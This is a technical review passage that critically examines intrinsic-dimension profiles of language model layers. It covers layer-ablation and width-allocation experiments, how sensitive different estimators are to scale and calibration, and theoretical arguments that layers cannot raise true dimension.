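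Clusters distort the dimension estimate most when they contain about as many points as the neighbourhoods. Suppose a cloud consists of tight clusters of 25 points. With $k=16$, a point's 16th neighbour is in its own cluster, but its 32nd is in another one, perhaps three times as far away. In an evenly filled space of dimension $d$, the typical ratio of these distances is about $2^{1/d}$, so a ratio of 3 would give an estimate of about 0.6 even if each cluster had twenty dimensions.

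The MMLU clusters are large enough to avoid this problem. With about 160 questions per subject, a point's 32 nearest neighbours can all come from the same subject. But the clusters affect what the estimate describes. It mostly reflects differences between questions on the same subject in the early layers of the 5-shot cloud, and between questions with the same answer letter after the peak in the fine-tuned model. Equal IDs before and after the peak can therefore describe different kinds of variation.

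## Experiments that alter the layers themselves

Probe accuracy rises at the peak in intrinsic dimension, but the high dimension could still be a by-product. A layer that encodes more about its input gives the representations more ways to differ, even if the model uses only a few of these differences.

Removing a layer tests whether the model needs what that layer computes. Baroni and colleagues have run this test, which the five-model study left to future work. Limiting the number of dimensions a layer can use tests the role of dimension more directly. Giving more capacity to layers with a higher ID tests whether those layers have more to compute.

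Limiting the ID of a layer's cloud is difficult because a cloud with an ID of around ten can spread over about a thousand linear directions, as in the Pythia models. Keeping 500 of these directions might hardly change the ID, while keeping only 20 would destroy a lot of other information. A drop in performance would therefore be informative only if the same restriction did less damage outside the peak. None of the experiments below limits the ID.

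### Removing one layer at a time

Cheng and colleagues cite two 2024 papers, by Gromov and colleagues and by Men and colleagues, which found that removing late layers, except the last, harms performance less than removing earlier ones. Late layers also approximate each other better than early layers do. In four of the five models that Cheng and colleagues studied, intrinsic dimension peaks at a relative depth of 0.2 to 0.6, so most late layers come after the peak.

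They consider this fully consistent with their account. But the layers before the peak are also early layers, so the finding shows a difference between early and late layers, not between the peak and all other layers. A simpler explanation is that removing an early layer changes the input to every layer after it, while removing a late one affects only a few. OPT-6.7B would provide a better test, since its peak extends to a relative depth of 0.72. If the peak matters, the layers that can be removed with little loss in performance should start later in OPT-6.7B than in the other models.

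Baroni and colleagues compared layers inside and outside the peak by removing each layer of their six models in turn and recording how often the model still predicted the same next token. When they removed a layer, they passed the previous layer's output straight to the next one. They used the matched sentences from their ID comparisons as inputs.

For the sentences with four clauses, this agreement dipped clearly within the ID peak in Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B, OLMo-2-13B and Pythia-12B. In Qwen-2.5-14B, the dip came just after the peak and affected only the nested sentences. In Gemma-2-9b, it came late in the peak and was stronger for the flat sentences, which join their clauses with "and". Removing a layer tended to change more predictions for nested sentences than for flat ones, most clearly in the earlier layers. A second score, based on all the predicted probabilities, gave similar results,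 so the dips do not just reflect near-ties between two likely tokens.

A dip in the middle is better evidence for the peak than a steady decline in importance with depth would be. However, with only six models and peaks that can be wide, the dips and peaks could overlap by chance. If every peak covered 14 of 32 layers, as some did in the earlier study, dips at random depths would fall inside the peak in at least four of six models about 23% of the time.

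The dip also disappeared when Baroni and colleagues repeated the test on sentences that separate the subject from its verb and on sentences with an ambiguous relative clause, such as "The friend of the mother who gave birth got cold". Only the first and last layers stood out. If a model analysed grammar and meaning in general at the peak, removing the layers there should have affected these sentences too.

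Baroni and colleagues conclude that the layers at the peak are crucial for nested input. Sentence length could also explain the result, because the four-clause sentences are longer than the others. Repeating the test on ordinary passages of different lengths would help separate the effect of length from that of nesting.

Baroni and colleagues describe the experiment as a proof of concept for a causal link between an ID peak and a layer's effect on the model's behaviour. But removing a layer removes everything it computes, so this experiment, like brain-tuning, does not control ID directly.

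### Weakening the feed-forward networks

Each feed-forward network expands a token's vector into a longer list of numbers, whose length is the network's width, and then compresses it again. In *Geometry-Guided Layerwise FFN Width Allocation in Transformers*, Mudarisov, Burtsev and State (2026) tested how much language models depend on the feed-forward network at each layer. They reduced the network's rank (the number of independent directions in which it can act) and measured the increase in validation loss, which is the average surprisal per token on text outside the training data.

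In seven models from the Llama, Gemma and Mistral families, removing part of a layer's rank raised the loss roughly in proportion to the share removed, as long as that share was not too large. The slope gives each layer's sensitivity. When several layers were weakened at once, the sum of the separate increases accounted for about 72% of the variation in the combined increase.

This comes closer to limiting the dimension than removing a whole layer does, but it restricts only what one network adds to the hidden representation. The representation still contains everything earlier layers added, so its ID may not fall.

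Mudarisov and colleagues also estimated the ID at each depth with TwoNN. The ID was generally lowest in the early layers and reached 4 to 5 in the middle of some larger Gemma models. They could therefore have tested whether layers with a higher ID are more sensitive, but they compared sensitivity only with other geometric measures.

### A width rule with a small role for ID

Feed-forward networks usually have the same width at every layer. Mudarisov and colleagues instead derived a separate width for each layer from a model of approximation error. They assume that a network of width $w$ has an error of $C\,w^{-3/d}$, where $C$ is the difficulty of the layer's computation and $d$ is the ID of its input. The higher the ID, the more slowly extra width reduces the error. Minimising the total error for a fixed total width gives

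$$w = \left(\frac{3C}{d\,\mu}\right)^{d/(3+d)},$$

where $\mu$ has the same value at every layer and makes the widths add up to the total. A minimum width applies where the formula would give less.

They cannot measure $C$ directly, so they replace it with "geometric work", the amount by which the feed-forward network rearranges a cloud of tokens. The ID mainly determines how strongly differences in work affect the width. A layer with four times the work of another gets twice the width if the ID is 3 at every layer, and 2.4 times if it is 5.

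When the vectors are scaled to equal length, most of the work occurs in the earliest layers, where the ID is generally lowest. The rule therefore tends to favour layers before the ID peak over those at the peak.

Mudarisov and colleagues trained models from scratch with five random seeds for each allocation, keeping the total at 440 million parameters. They compared two versions of their rule against uniform width and against a cosine taper, which narrows the networks smoothly with depth without using ID.

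| Allocation | Validation loss | Change from uniform |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform width | 3.449 | – |
| Cosine taper | 3.446 | −0.003 |
| Work measured by changes in loops in the cloud | 3.430 | −0.019 |
| Work measured by changes in distances between tokens | 3.433 | −0.016 |
| Reversed profile, from unscaled vectors | 3.515 | +0.066 |

The cosine taper, the allocation that ignores ID, did less well, but it may be a weak baseline here. In the study that introduced it, Bayat and colleagues found that it lowered perplexity from 16.28 to 14.44, a reduction in loss of about 0.12. The differences between allocations are also small compared with the variation between seeds, which has a standard deviation of at least 0.022. For each seed, all the allocations used the same starting weights and data order, which makes comparisons more precise, but Mudarisov and colleagues do not report how much the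 differences varied between seeds.

Even a reliable improvement would show little about ID, because every version of the rule also uses geometric work. To test whether the measured ID contributes anything, one could keep the work profile and set $d$ to the same value at every layer.

### Larger experts where the ID is higher

Wang and colleagues used ID more directly in their mixture-of-experts models. These models compress each token's vector before passing it to the experts, so each expert has two adjustable dimensions, the length of its input and its internal width. The smaller of the two limits how many independent directions the expert's output can vary in. Wang and colleagues proposed that layers with a higher ID need larger experts.

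They used only two expert sizes. The early layers have many small experts and the remaining layers have fewer, larger ones, which keeps the number of parameters and the amount of computation per layer almost constant. In the 3.4B model, each of the first four mixture-of-experts layers has 640 experts and uses 20 per token, while each of the other seven has 448 and uses 14. Every layer before the boundary must have a lower ID than every layer after it. Several boundaries meet this condition, and they used the ones where the gap in ID is largest.

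| Allocation | Loss, 3.4B model | Loss, 8B model |
|---|---|---|
| Small experts at every layer | 2.2391 | 2.1041 |
| Large experts at every layer | 2.2305 | 2.1038 |
| Small early, large later (guided by ID) | 2.2234 | 2.0956 |
| Large early, small later, same boundary | 2.2422 | 2.1092 |
| Large early, small later, same number of each | 2.2433 | 2.1088 |

The order matters, because reversing it makes the loss worse than using either size throughout. The ID-guided models also had the highest average scores on nine question-answering tasks, 0.6 and 0.9 percentage points above the better uniform model with compressed inputs.

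Part of the improvement comes from the choice of uniform baseline. In a separate test of expert shapes, Wang and colleagues found uniform models with lower losses, 2.2281 at 3.4B and 2.1024 at 8B. Against these, the advantage falls from 0.0071 to 0.0047 for the 3.4B model and from 0.0082 to 0.0068 for the 8B model. That is still about four times the standard deviation between repeated runs.

However, the allocation may not need ID. In both models, it uses small experts in roughly the first third of the layers and large ones after that, a rule that a designer could arrive at without measuring ID. Wang and colleagues did not test an allocation based on any other property that changes with depth. In the 3.4B model, moving the boundary by one layer in either direction raised the loss by at most 0.0019, so its exact position hardly matters.

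The design also doesn't distinguish the peak from the layers after it, which get the same large experts. Small experts may suit the early layers for a reason unrelated to abstraction. Copies of the same word probably still cluster together there, and many small experts could specialise in different words. Giving large experts only to the layers at the peak would test more directly whether those layers need them.

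### An allocation based on linear dimension

*Measuring Layer-wise Intrinsic Dimensionality of FFNs in LLMs via PCA* makes stricter comparisons, but it measures linear dimension inside the feed-forward networks instead of the ID of hidden representations. At each layer, it counts the principal components needed to reconstruct the network's internal activations with an average cosine similarity of 0.99. It then uses that number as the layer's width in a smaller copy of the model and trains the copy to reproduce the original's predictions.

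The table shows the advantage of this allocation in average accuracy on five benchmarks, in percentage points. All copies of a model have almost the same total width.

| Original model | Over uniform width | Over the reversed profile |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 2.28 | 4.63 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 2.50 | 5.52 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.88 | 2.05 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.52 | 0.99 |

Another rule ignores dimension and uses the similarity between each layer's input and output. It scored 3.4 points lower than the PCA rule on Qwen2.5-3B and 1.4 points lower on Gemma-3-4B, which is also below uniform width. Simply widening the middle layers doesn't work either. In single runs, Llama-3-8B reached 61.72% with its own profile but 60.53% with Qwen3-8B's profile, which widens the middle more. That is slightly below the 60.85% it reached with uniform width.

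The study is therefore good evidence that layers differ in how much width they can use, but that width does not follow the ID peak. The linear dimension is higher in the middle third of the layers than in the outer thirds in 76% of 58 models. The exceptions include Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, which both have a clear ID peak in their middle layers.

The advantage also appeared only during retraining. Immediately after the cut, the copy of Qwen3-8B with uniform width scored 51.47% and the one with PCA-based widths scored 49.92%. After 1,000 training steps, the PCA-based copy scored 66.10% and the uniform copy 63.05%. The measured dimension was thus a better guide to where a retrained model could use width than to which parts the original model could lose without retraining.

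### Uneven capacity or a distinct phase

A lower overall loss from allocating capacity unevenly is weak evidence for an abstraction phase. Layers could need different amounts of capacity even if processing changed gradually across layers, and overall loss does not measure which kind of processing improved. The layer-removal results of Baroni and colleagues are more relevant because the effect of removing a layer depends on the type of sentence and, in most of the models, on whether the layer lies within the peak. These results support a role for the peak layers in handling long, nested sentences, which is much narrower than general abstraction.

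Removing layers and then repeating the probing tasks would test the broader claim. If the peak is an abstraction phase, removing one of its layers should make it harder to detect swapped or out-of-place words at later layers, while removing a layer elsewhere should do less damage. Sentence length and other surface properties should not show the same pattern. The comparison should include OPT-6.7B, where the damage should occur later than in the other models. This result would show that the layers at the peak do distinct work, but not that the work requires a high dimension.

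## What happens to the profile when the estimator or the scale changes

In the tests so far, an ID profile usually still rises and then falls when the estimator or the neighbourhood scale changes, but its peak can move by up to a quarter of the network's depth and its values can differ several-fold. The case for an abstraction phase depends mainly on the profile's shape and the layer where it peaks. Comparisons between models, such as the finding that larger ones have higher peaks, also depend on the values.

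### Halving and doubling the scale

Cheng and colleagues chose the scale $k$ for GRIDE by eye, usually near 32, and used the same value at every layer. As a check, they halved and doubled $k$ in all five models. The profiles kept their shape, and the dimension estimates changed very little.

*Abstraction Induces the Brain Alignment of Language and Speech Models* repeats this check on six language models and three speech models and lists the layer where the ID peaks at each scale.

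| Model (layers) | Chosen $k$ | Peak at $k/2$ | Peak at $k$ | Peak at $2k$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-125M (12) | 64 | 11 | 9 | 9 |
| OPT-1.3B (24) | 32 | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| OPT-13B (40) | 32 | 26 | 25 | 23 |
| Pythia-160M (12) | 128 | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| Pythia-410M (24) | 128 | 11 | 12 | 16 |
| Pythia-6.9B (32) | 16 | 13 | 13 | 13 |
| WavLM-base-plus (12) | 2, then 1 | 8 | 9 | 6 |
| WavLM-large (24) | 2, then 1 | 19 | 20 | 19 |
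| Whisper-large encoder (32) | 16 | 26 | 30 | 30 |

The paper calls the position of the peak quite robust. The largest shifts it notes are four layers, in Pythia-410M and Whisper, where the curve is nearly flat around the peak. But the largest shift relative to depth is in WavLM-base-plus, where doubling $k$ moves the peak from layer 9 to layer 6 of 12.

These shifts weaken the link between the ID peak and the brain recordings. At the chosen scales, the relative depths of the ID peak and the best fMRI layer have a correlation of about 0.95 across the nine models. With the peak positions in the table, the correlation falls to about 0.81 at half the scale and 0.72 at double. The correlations across layers within each model change less. Apart from WavLM-base-plus, the only one that changes by more than 0.1 is the fMRI correlation for OPT-125M, which drops from 0.90 to 0.69 when $k$ is halved.

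The WavLM models also show that one scale may not suit a whole network. Their estimates depended on $k$ differently in early and late layers, so the researchers switched from $k=2$ to $k=1$. A scale of 1 cannot be halved, because $k$ must be a whole number of neighbours, so it is unclear what the halved profile means for the later layers.

### Why this check is weak

The researchers chose $k$ because the estimate hardly changed near it, so nearby scales should give similar estimates. *Abstraction Induces the Brain Alignment of Language and Speech Models* acknowledges that this stability is "by design". Because the same $k$ is used for many layers, comparing nearby scales can still reveal a layer whose estimate plateaus elsewhere, but it cannot show whether the plateau is at the right distance.

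The check also covers only a narrow range of distances when the dimension is high. Going from $k=16$ to $k=64$ increases the distance to the $k$-th neighbor by 15% in a 10-dimensional cloud but by only 5% in a 30-dimensional one, so the check is weakest for the values at the peak.

Schulte and Rügamer used a wider range of scales that did not depend on finding a plateau. They computed GRIDE profiles at $k=1$, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 for Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B-v0.3 and Pythia-6.9B, using the last tokens of 10,000 WikiText prompts. The estimates rose in the early layers of all three models, so the rise does not depend on choosing a plateau by eye. But in 30 dimensions the 32nd neighbour is only 12% further away than the first, so even this range does not extend far beyond the nearest points. Schulte and Rügamer also summarised each model by the average of its six profiles and did not give the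 peak layer for each scale.

Raising $k$ further helps less than one might expect. The widest scale analysis in *Abstraction Induces the Brain Alignment of Language and Speech Models* goes up to $k=4{,}096$, where GRIDE uses the 8,192nd neighbour in a cloud of 10,000 points. If the growth law held that far, in 30 dimensions this neighbour would be only 35% further away than the nearest neighbour. At this $k$ the neighbourhood contains most of the cloud, so the estimate is no longer local.

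For some point clouds, changing the scale also changes the profile's shape, as Osman and colleagues found in Qwen3-8B when many passages ended in the same noun. A profile that is stable for varied text may therefore not be stable for templates or repeated words.

### TwoNN and maximum likelihood

*Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* applies two estimators to the same point clouds from six small models. Both put the peak in the middle layers, but the maximum-likelihood estimator of Levina and Bickel gives peaks 20 to 39% higher than TwoNN does. At the input layer, maximum likelihood gives inflated values that could look like an extra peak.

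Agreement between the two estimators' main peaks is only moderately strong evidence, because both estimators use ratios of neighbour distances and assume a locally constant density. Data that violate this assumption can bias both estimates in the same way.

Smaller features are less stable. For example, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B showed a second peak with GRIDE but not with TwoNN, although the texts also differed.

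*Interpretable intrinsic dimension estimation through componentwise calibration of distance and angle* (Huang, Chen and Chung, 2026) compared ten estimators on 24 artificial shapes of known dimension. TwoNN had a mean error of 11%, and 44% of its estimates were off by more than 10%. The figures for maximum likelihood were 19% and 60%. DANCo was the most accurate, with a mean error of 6%. Unlike the others, it combines distances with angles and compares both with simulated data.

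### One calibration choice, several-fold differences

For each candidate dimension, DANCo simulates a cloud with as many points as the real data, spread evenly through a ball. It then picks the dimension whose simulated neighbour distances and angles best match those of the real data. Because the simulated clouds are as sparse as the real data, much of the error caused by having too few points cancels.

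The angles are between the lines from a point to its nearest neighbours. In higher dimensions they cluster more tightly around a typical value, so their spread helps estimate the dimension. The typical angle is about 90° if the sample is dense. In a sparse, high-dimensional cloud it approaches 60°, because almost all points are equally far apart and any three form a nearly equilateral triangle.

Huang and colleagues show that the typical angle also depends on whether the vectors differ in length. Measure lengths from the centre of the cloud, and suppose that two neighbours of a point have $a$ and $b$ times its length. If the dimension is high and the vectors are nearly perpendicular, the angle $\theta$ between the lines to these neighbours satisfies

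$$\cos\theta \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{(1+a^2)(1+b^2)}}.$$

This gives 60° when the lengths are equal. If the point has length 1.2 and both neighbours have length 1, the angle is about 54°. When lengths vary, neighbours are often shorter than the point, because shorter vectors are closer to everything else.

The original DANCo, which Huang and colleagues call "Full" matching, compares both the typical angle and the spread with the simulations. Their alternative, "Profiled" matching, compares only the spread. If the typical angle is smaller than in any simulated cloud, Full matching penalises high candidate dimensions most, because their simulated angles are so tightly clustered that the mismatch is least likely there. This makes the estimate far too low.

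They tested this on 70-dimensional Gaussian clouds after multiplying each vector by a random factor whose logarithm had a standard deviation of 0.25. Full matching gave a dimension of 22.8, and Profiled matching gave 66.7. After they divided out the factors, Full matching gave 71.9.

The choice had a much larger effect on four convolutional networks trained on ImageNet. Huang and colleagues used sets of 500 images, each set from a single category, and combined each kind of angle matching with GRIDE distances. The table gives median estimates at the layer where the Profiled curve peaks and at the output.

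| Network | Relative depth of the peak | Full, peak | Profiled, peak | Full, output | Profiled, output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 0.22 | 17 | 115 | 22 | 22 |
| VGG-16 | 0.24 | 18 | 197 | 18 | 20 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.47 | 37 | 248 | 29 | 33 |
| ResNet-34 | 0.43 | 37 | 245 | 24 | 31 |

The Profiled and Full estimates nearly agree at the output but differ by a factor of 6.6 to 11 at the peak. Huang and colleagues report that the Profiled estimate, TwoNN and maximum likelihood all rise and then fall with depth, which supports the general shape. The Full estimate does not follow this pattern. In AlexNet it is lower at the supposed peak than at the output, and in VGG-16 it is the same at both.

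Profiled matching is the better choice here because the typical angles at every layer were smaller than in the simulations, as they were in the test with stretched vectors. But that test used only one true dimension, 70, so it only weakly supports values near 250.

The position of the peak also depends slightly on the estimator. In AlexNet, the TwoNN estimate peaks at 69 in the first pooling layer, while the Profiled estimate peaks in the second, where TwoNN gives 65. The three methods give 17, 65 and 115 at the second pooling layer.

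These networks are not transformers, and the study has no language data, but its results on vector length raise a problem for transformers too. When Huang and colleagues increased the variation in length, even a calibrated estimate that used only distances, not angles, rose from 65 to 84, although the true dimension stayed at 70. If vector lengths vary more at some layers of a language model than at others, the estimated ID could change for that reason alone. The relative spread of lengths matters, not their average, so the estimate could depend on whether a study records vectors before or after normalisation.

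However, normalising the data does not simply recover a true value. Giving every ImageNet picture of a koala the same contrast raised the Full estimate from 25 to 72 and the Profiled estimate from 45 to 70. The two estimates were then nearly equal, but both were much higher than before.

### Linear and nonlinear dimension

Linear and neighbour-based measures capture different things, so a difference between their curves is not necessarily an error. Lee and colleagues found that the linear dimension and the ID of Pythia's representations respond differently to the same change in the text. They conclude that the ID reflects the meaning of the combined words, while the linear dimension reflects more superficial features of how the words combine. If so, a linear profile could miss the changes in an abstraction phase, or respond to variety in wording that has little to do with meaning.

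Different linear measures also give different profiles. Cheng and Antonello found that the participation ratio mostly increases with depth in Pythia-6.9B. Schulte and Rügamer used the entropy of the covariance eigenvalues, which is high when the variance is spread over many directions. In the same model, this entropy rises early and falls later, much like the GRIDE estimate. It also rises and then falls in Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B.

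The participation ratio, the entropy and the PCA dimension use the same eigenvalues but weight them differently. Suppose one direction carries half of the variance and 500 others share the rest equally. The participation ratio is then about 4, the entropy converted into an equivalent number of equal directions is about 45, and the PCA dimension at a 90% threshold is 401. A change in the dominant direction can therefore move the participation ratio a lot while barely changing the PCA dimension.

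The gene-activity model in *EVA* (Scienta Team, 2026) is an extreme case. It is a transformer trained on human and mouse tissue samples, and at its last layer a single direction carries 97.5% of the variance between samples, so the participation ratio can be at most 1.05. The neighbour-based ID could still be much higher. If the other 2.5% were spread over 20 directions, samples at similar positions along the main direction would differ mostly in those 20, so their nearest neighbours would depend on those directions.

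*Abstraction Induces the Brain Alignment of Language and Speech Models* reports that linear measures predict brain activity less well than the ID does, although the PCA dimension did about as well as the ID in Cheng and Antonello's earlier comparison.

### Underestimates that flatten a peak

Neighbour-based estimates are too low in high dimensions, and the error grows with the dimension. Schulte and Rügamer showed this with 5,000 points spread evenly through balls of increasing dimension, using 20 random samples for each dimension. The TwoNN and maximum-likelihood estimates both fell further below the true value as the dimension rose, and changing the number of neighbours in the maximum-likelihood estimator did not fix this. Placing a 50-dimensional ball in spaces with more and more axes hardly changed the estimates.

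A sphere shows where the error comes from. Take points spread evenly over a $d$-dimensional sphere of radius 1, and let $t$ be the cosine of the angle between two of them as seen from the centre. Its probability density $f(t)$ is proportional to $(1-t^2)^{(d-2)/2}$, and the distance between the points is $r=\sqrt{2(1-t)}$. If $P(t)$ is the share of points within that distance, the growth rate there is

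$$\frac{d\ln P}{d\ln r} = 2(1-t)\,\frac{f(t)}{P(t)}.$$

As $r$ shrinks to zero, this approaches $d$. But the nearest neighbour in a high-dimensional cloud is far away, and at that distance the sphere's curvature slows the growth. The growth rates for 10,000 points are roughly as follows.

| True dimension | At the nearest neighbour | Between the 32nd and 64th neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.6 | 8.9 |
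| 20 | 17 | 15 |
| 30 | 24 | 21 |
| 50 | 35 | 29 |
| 100 | 56 | 46 |
| 200 | 87 | 69 |

The first column of estimates approximates what TwoNN would give, and the second what GRIDE would give at $k=32$. Real representations do not lie on perfect spheres, so these figures cannot be used to correct real estimates, but they show how strongly the error can depend on the true dimension.

Suppose the true dimension over seven layers is 10, 20, 30, 50, 30, 20 and 10. GRIDE at $k=32$ would give about 9, 15, 21, 29, 21, 15 and 9. The fivefold rise shrinks to a little over threefold, and five layers instead of three reach at least half the maximum. An underestimate of this kind makes a model's peak look lower and broader than it is, and makes the peaks of different models look more alike.

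If the error depends only on the true dimension, a higher dimension still gives a higher estimate, so the error cannot move the maximum or create a false one. This is the usual defence of profiles whose values are only lower bounds. It fails if the error also depends on other properties that change from layer to layer, such as variation in vector length, clustering of the points or the amount of noise. Schulte and Rügamer argue that the true dimension cannot rise across layers, and conclude that the error must depend on such properties.

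### Noise and regular spacing

Noise raises estimates, especially where the true dimension is low. Huang and colleagues added noise whose typical size was 40% of the distance to the tenth neighbour. On 14 of their shapes, this moved a calibrated estimate based on the nearest neighbour from 1% too low to 12% too high, and one based on GRIDE from 2% too low to 9% too high.

Using more distant neighbours makes GRIDE less sensitive to noise but also less accurate on clean data. With 2,500 points and no noise, the mean error of the Full version with GRIDE distances rose from 7% to 17% as the furthest neighbour it used moved from about the fifth to the 20th. Twenty neighbours are 0.8% of 2,500 points, close to the 0.64% that GRIDE covers at $k=32$ in a cloud of 10,000. The scales common in language studies may therefore be large enough to cause substantial errors, although the size of the errors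 also depends on calibration and the shape of the cloud.

TwoNN can fail without any noise if the points are too regular. Imagine 1,000 points at equal intervals along a helix whose turns are far apart. Every point except the two at the ends has one neighbour on each side at the same distance, so $r_2/r_1$ is 1 and its logarithm is 0. At each end, the second neighbour is about twice as far away as the first, which contributes $\ln 2$. The maximum-likelihood estimate is then

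$$\hat d \approx \frac{1000}{2\ln 2} \approx 721$$

for a curve whose dimension is 1. Adding more points at equal intervals makes the estimate grow without limit. GRIDE at $k=2$ avoids the problem, because the fourth neighbour is twice as far away as the second for nearly every point, and gives about 1.2.

Ordinary text is unlikely to produce such regular spacing. Artificial prompts, such as arithmetic questions that include every number in a range, might come closer. Comparing $k=1$ with $k=2$ would reveal the problem and require almost no extra computation.

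### What a profile study should report

A reader needs the estimate for every layer at every scale from $k=1$ upwards, and the layer where it peaks at each scale, not just one profile at a chosen $k$. The ratio of the largest to the smallest neighbour distance at each layer would show the range of distances those scales cover. If the peak stays in place while the distance changes by only 5%, the study should report this.

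The most useful addition for interpreting the estimated dimensions would be a simulation on data of known dimension, using the same number of points and the same estimator. If true dimensions of 20 and 50 gave estimates of 15 and 29, readers could see how much the profile understates differences in dimension. Repeating the simulation with noise, clusters and varying vector lengths similar to those in the real data would show whether these alone could produce a peak. Recomputing the profile with the real vectors scaled to equal length would test the effect of length directly.

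The study should also specify the exact version of its estimator, including how it averages over points and which ratios it discards, and how it treats duplicates. A linear profile is worth adding if the study states the measure and any threshold. Error bars should come from fresh samples of inputs. If the study makes a claim about where the peak lies, it should give a range of layers that covers the variation across both samples and scales.

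## Whether a layer can raise the dimension at all

An ID peak can be an expansion only if a layer can give a cloud of points more dimensions than it had before. Schulte and Rügamer argue in a 2026 AISTATS paper that this is impossible. Their argument combines a strict definition of dimension, a property of neural network layers and a fact about the estimators.

### Why limited stretching adds no dimensions

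The definition is the pointwise dimension. Let $\mu(B(x,r))$ be the probability that a random input's vector lies within distance $r$ of the point $x$. The pointwise dimension at $x$ is

$$d_\mu(x) = \lim_{r\to 0}\frac{\ln \mu(B(x,r))}{\ln r}.$$

On a flat sheet this probability is proportional to $r^2$ at small distances, so the limit is 2.

The property of layers is a limit on how far they can stretch distances. A function $f$ is Lipschitz if there is a constant $L$ such that

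$$\lVert f(x)-f(x')\rVert \le L\,\lVert x-x'\rVert$$

for every pair of points. With $L=5$, for example, two vectors end up at most five times as far apart as they started.

Such a layer sends every point within $r/L$ of $x$ to a point within $r$ of $f(x)$. The ball of radius $r$ around $f(x)$ therefore holds at least as much probability as the ball of radius $r/L$ around $x$. If the probability in the ball around $x$ shrinks like $(r/L)^d$ as $r$ goes to zero, the probability in the ball around $f(x)$ cannot shrink faster. Because $L$ is constant, it doesn't affect the exponent, so the dimension at $f(x)$ is at most $d$.

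Applying this to each layer in turn gives the theorem. If $\mu_\ell$ is the distribution of the vectors after layer $\ell$, then

$$d_{\mu_\ell}(f_\ell(x)) \le d_{\mu_{\ell-1}}(x).$$

Schulte and Rügamer prove the same for the Hausdorff dimension, another strict definition, which depends on how efficiently small sets can cover the cloud. Continuity alone would not guarantee this result. The Hilbert curve is continuous, but it turns a one-dimensional segment into a full two-dimensional square, and it stretches some small distances by arbitrarily large factors.

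The TwoNN, GRIDE and Levina-Bickel estimators all approach the pointwise dimension as the sample grows and the neighbours get closer. Researchers knew that the estimates are too low in high dimensions, but many assumed that a higher estimate still meant a higher dimension. That assumption fails if the estimate rises where the true dimension cannot. Schulte and Rügamer conclude that the estimates are "not at all indicative" of the true dimensions, even for comparisons between layers.

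The theorem still applies to a mixture of manifolds, because the pointwise dimension is defined separately at each point. In the image classifier ResNet-34, the estimate also rises when it is computed from a single class of images.

The proof is sound, but it doesn't fully support the conclusion. A rising estimate shows only that the estimator puts those particular layers in the wrong order, and it may still be informative about others. The conclusion also requires that transformer layers are Lipschitz and that the measured point clouds are the ones the theorem describes.

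### Attention, normalisation and routing

Most parts of a network clearly limit stretching, including linear maps, the usual activation functions and the addition of a layer's output to its input. But *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih, 2020) proved that standard attention is not Lipschitz if its inputs can be arbitrarily large. A token whose vector is zero attends equally to all tokens. If its vector moves slightly, its attention shifts, and the effect on the output grows with the spread of the other tokens' vectors. That spread has no upper limit, so no single constant $L$ works for all inputs.

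Attention is Lipschitz on a bounded set of inputs. Schulte and Rügamer acknowledge the exception in an appendix and restrict their result to bounded sets where necessary. The Lipschitz constant $L$ can be large. In *How Smooth Is Attention?*, Castin, Ablin and Peyré (2023) found that for bounded inputs it grows at most like the square root of the number of tokens, and that this bound is tight for reasonable sequence lengths. But its size doesn't affect the theorem, because $L$ drops out of the limit.

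The pointwise result holds even without the restriction to bounded inputs. The proof uses only a small ball around one point, so it needs a limit on stretching only near that point. The review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) notes that standard attention has such a limit near every point.

Normalisation layers divide a vector by a measure of its size, which could enormously stretch distances between vectors near zero. Implementations add a small constant $\varepsilon$ inside the square root used to compute that size. For RMSNorm, the version in Llama models, this limits the stretching to a factor of $1/\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, apart from the learned weights. With $\varepsilon = 10^{-5}$, that factor is about 316.

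The routing step in mixture-of-experts models is a real exception, because a tiny change in a token's vector can send it to different experts and make the output jump. Schulte and Rügamer list this kind of selection among the operations their theorem does not cover. Routing still cannot raise the dimension. The router divides the inputs into a finite number of regions, and within each region the same experts process every token, so the layer is Lipschitz there. A finite union of pieces has no higher dimension than its highest-dimensional piece.

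### The cloud that the theorem describes

The theorem compares a cloud of points with its image under the next layer. It applies to a convolutional network if each point contains all of a layer's activations, as in the profiles of Ansuini and colleagues. The rise they measured therefore cannot be a rise in the true dimension.

The theorem does not apply to a last-token cloud on its own, because the last token's new vector also depends on the old vectors of all the tokens before it, so the new cloud is not a function of the old one. Consider inputs of two tokens, where the first token's vector varies along one direction and the second token's along another. Before attention, the last-token cloud is a line. If attention adds part of the first token's vector to the second, the cloud fills a plane. Its true dimension rises from 1 to 2 without violating the theorem, because the two tokens together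 already varied in two dimensions.

The theorem does limit the dimension of all the token vectors taken together. The dimension of a last-token cloud can never exceed that limit, but it can rise from layer to layer below it. The same is true of mean-pooled clouds, because the average after a layer is not a function of the average before it.

Vision transformers provide the clearest case. Schulte and Rügamer profile them using the CLS token, an extra token that the model adds to every image to collect information about it. At the input, this token has the same vector for every image, so the cloud of vectors is a single point, with dimension zero. Once attention has added information from the image, the vectors differ. If images vary continuously, the true dimension has to rise.

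Schulte and Rügamer explain that the last token draws on all earlier positions, but they still describe rising last-token estimates as a violation of the theorem. The theorem alone does not rule out a rise in dimension for these clouds.

### Text as a set of dimension zero

Their second argument closes this gap for language models. A model has a finite vocabulary, and every prompt has a finite length. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, for example, there are $10^{100}$ possible sequences of 20 tokens, so these sequences can produce only finitely many vectors at any layer. Allowing prompts of every finite length makes the set infinite but still countable, meaning that its members could be listed one by one.

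A countable set has a Hausdorff dimension of zero. The pointwise dimension is also zero, because each possible vector has some positive probability $c$. However small the ball around it, the probability inside is at least $c$, so

$$0 \le \frac{\ln \mu(B(x,r))}{\ln r} \le \frac{\ln c}{\ln r} \to 0.$$

This holds for every layer and every way of choosing the points. The strict dimension of a language model's representations is therefore always zero, and estimates of 10 or 30 are far from it.

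Schulte and Rügamer do not extend this argument to images. They regard the limited precision of a digital picture as a technical approximation because light varies continuously, whereas nothing lies halfway between two words. That is a reasonable view of light and words, but mathematically the argument applies to digital pictures too, because the number of possible pictures of a given size is also finite.

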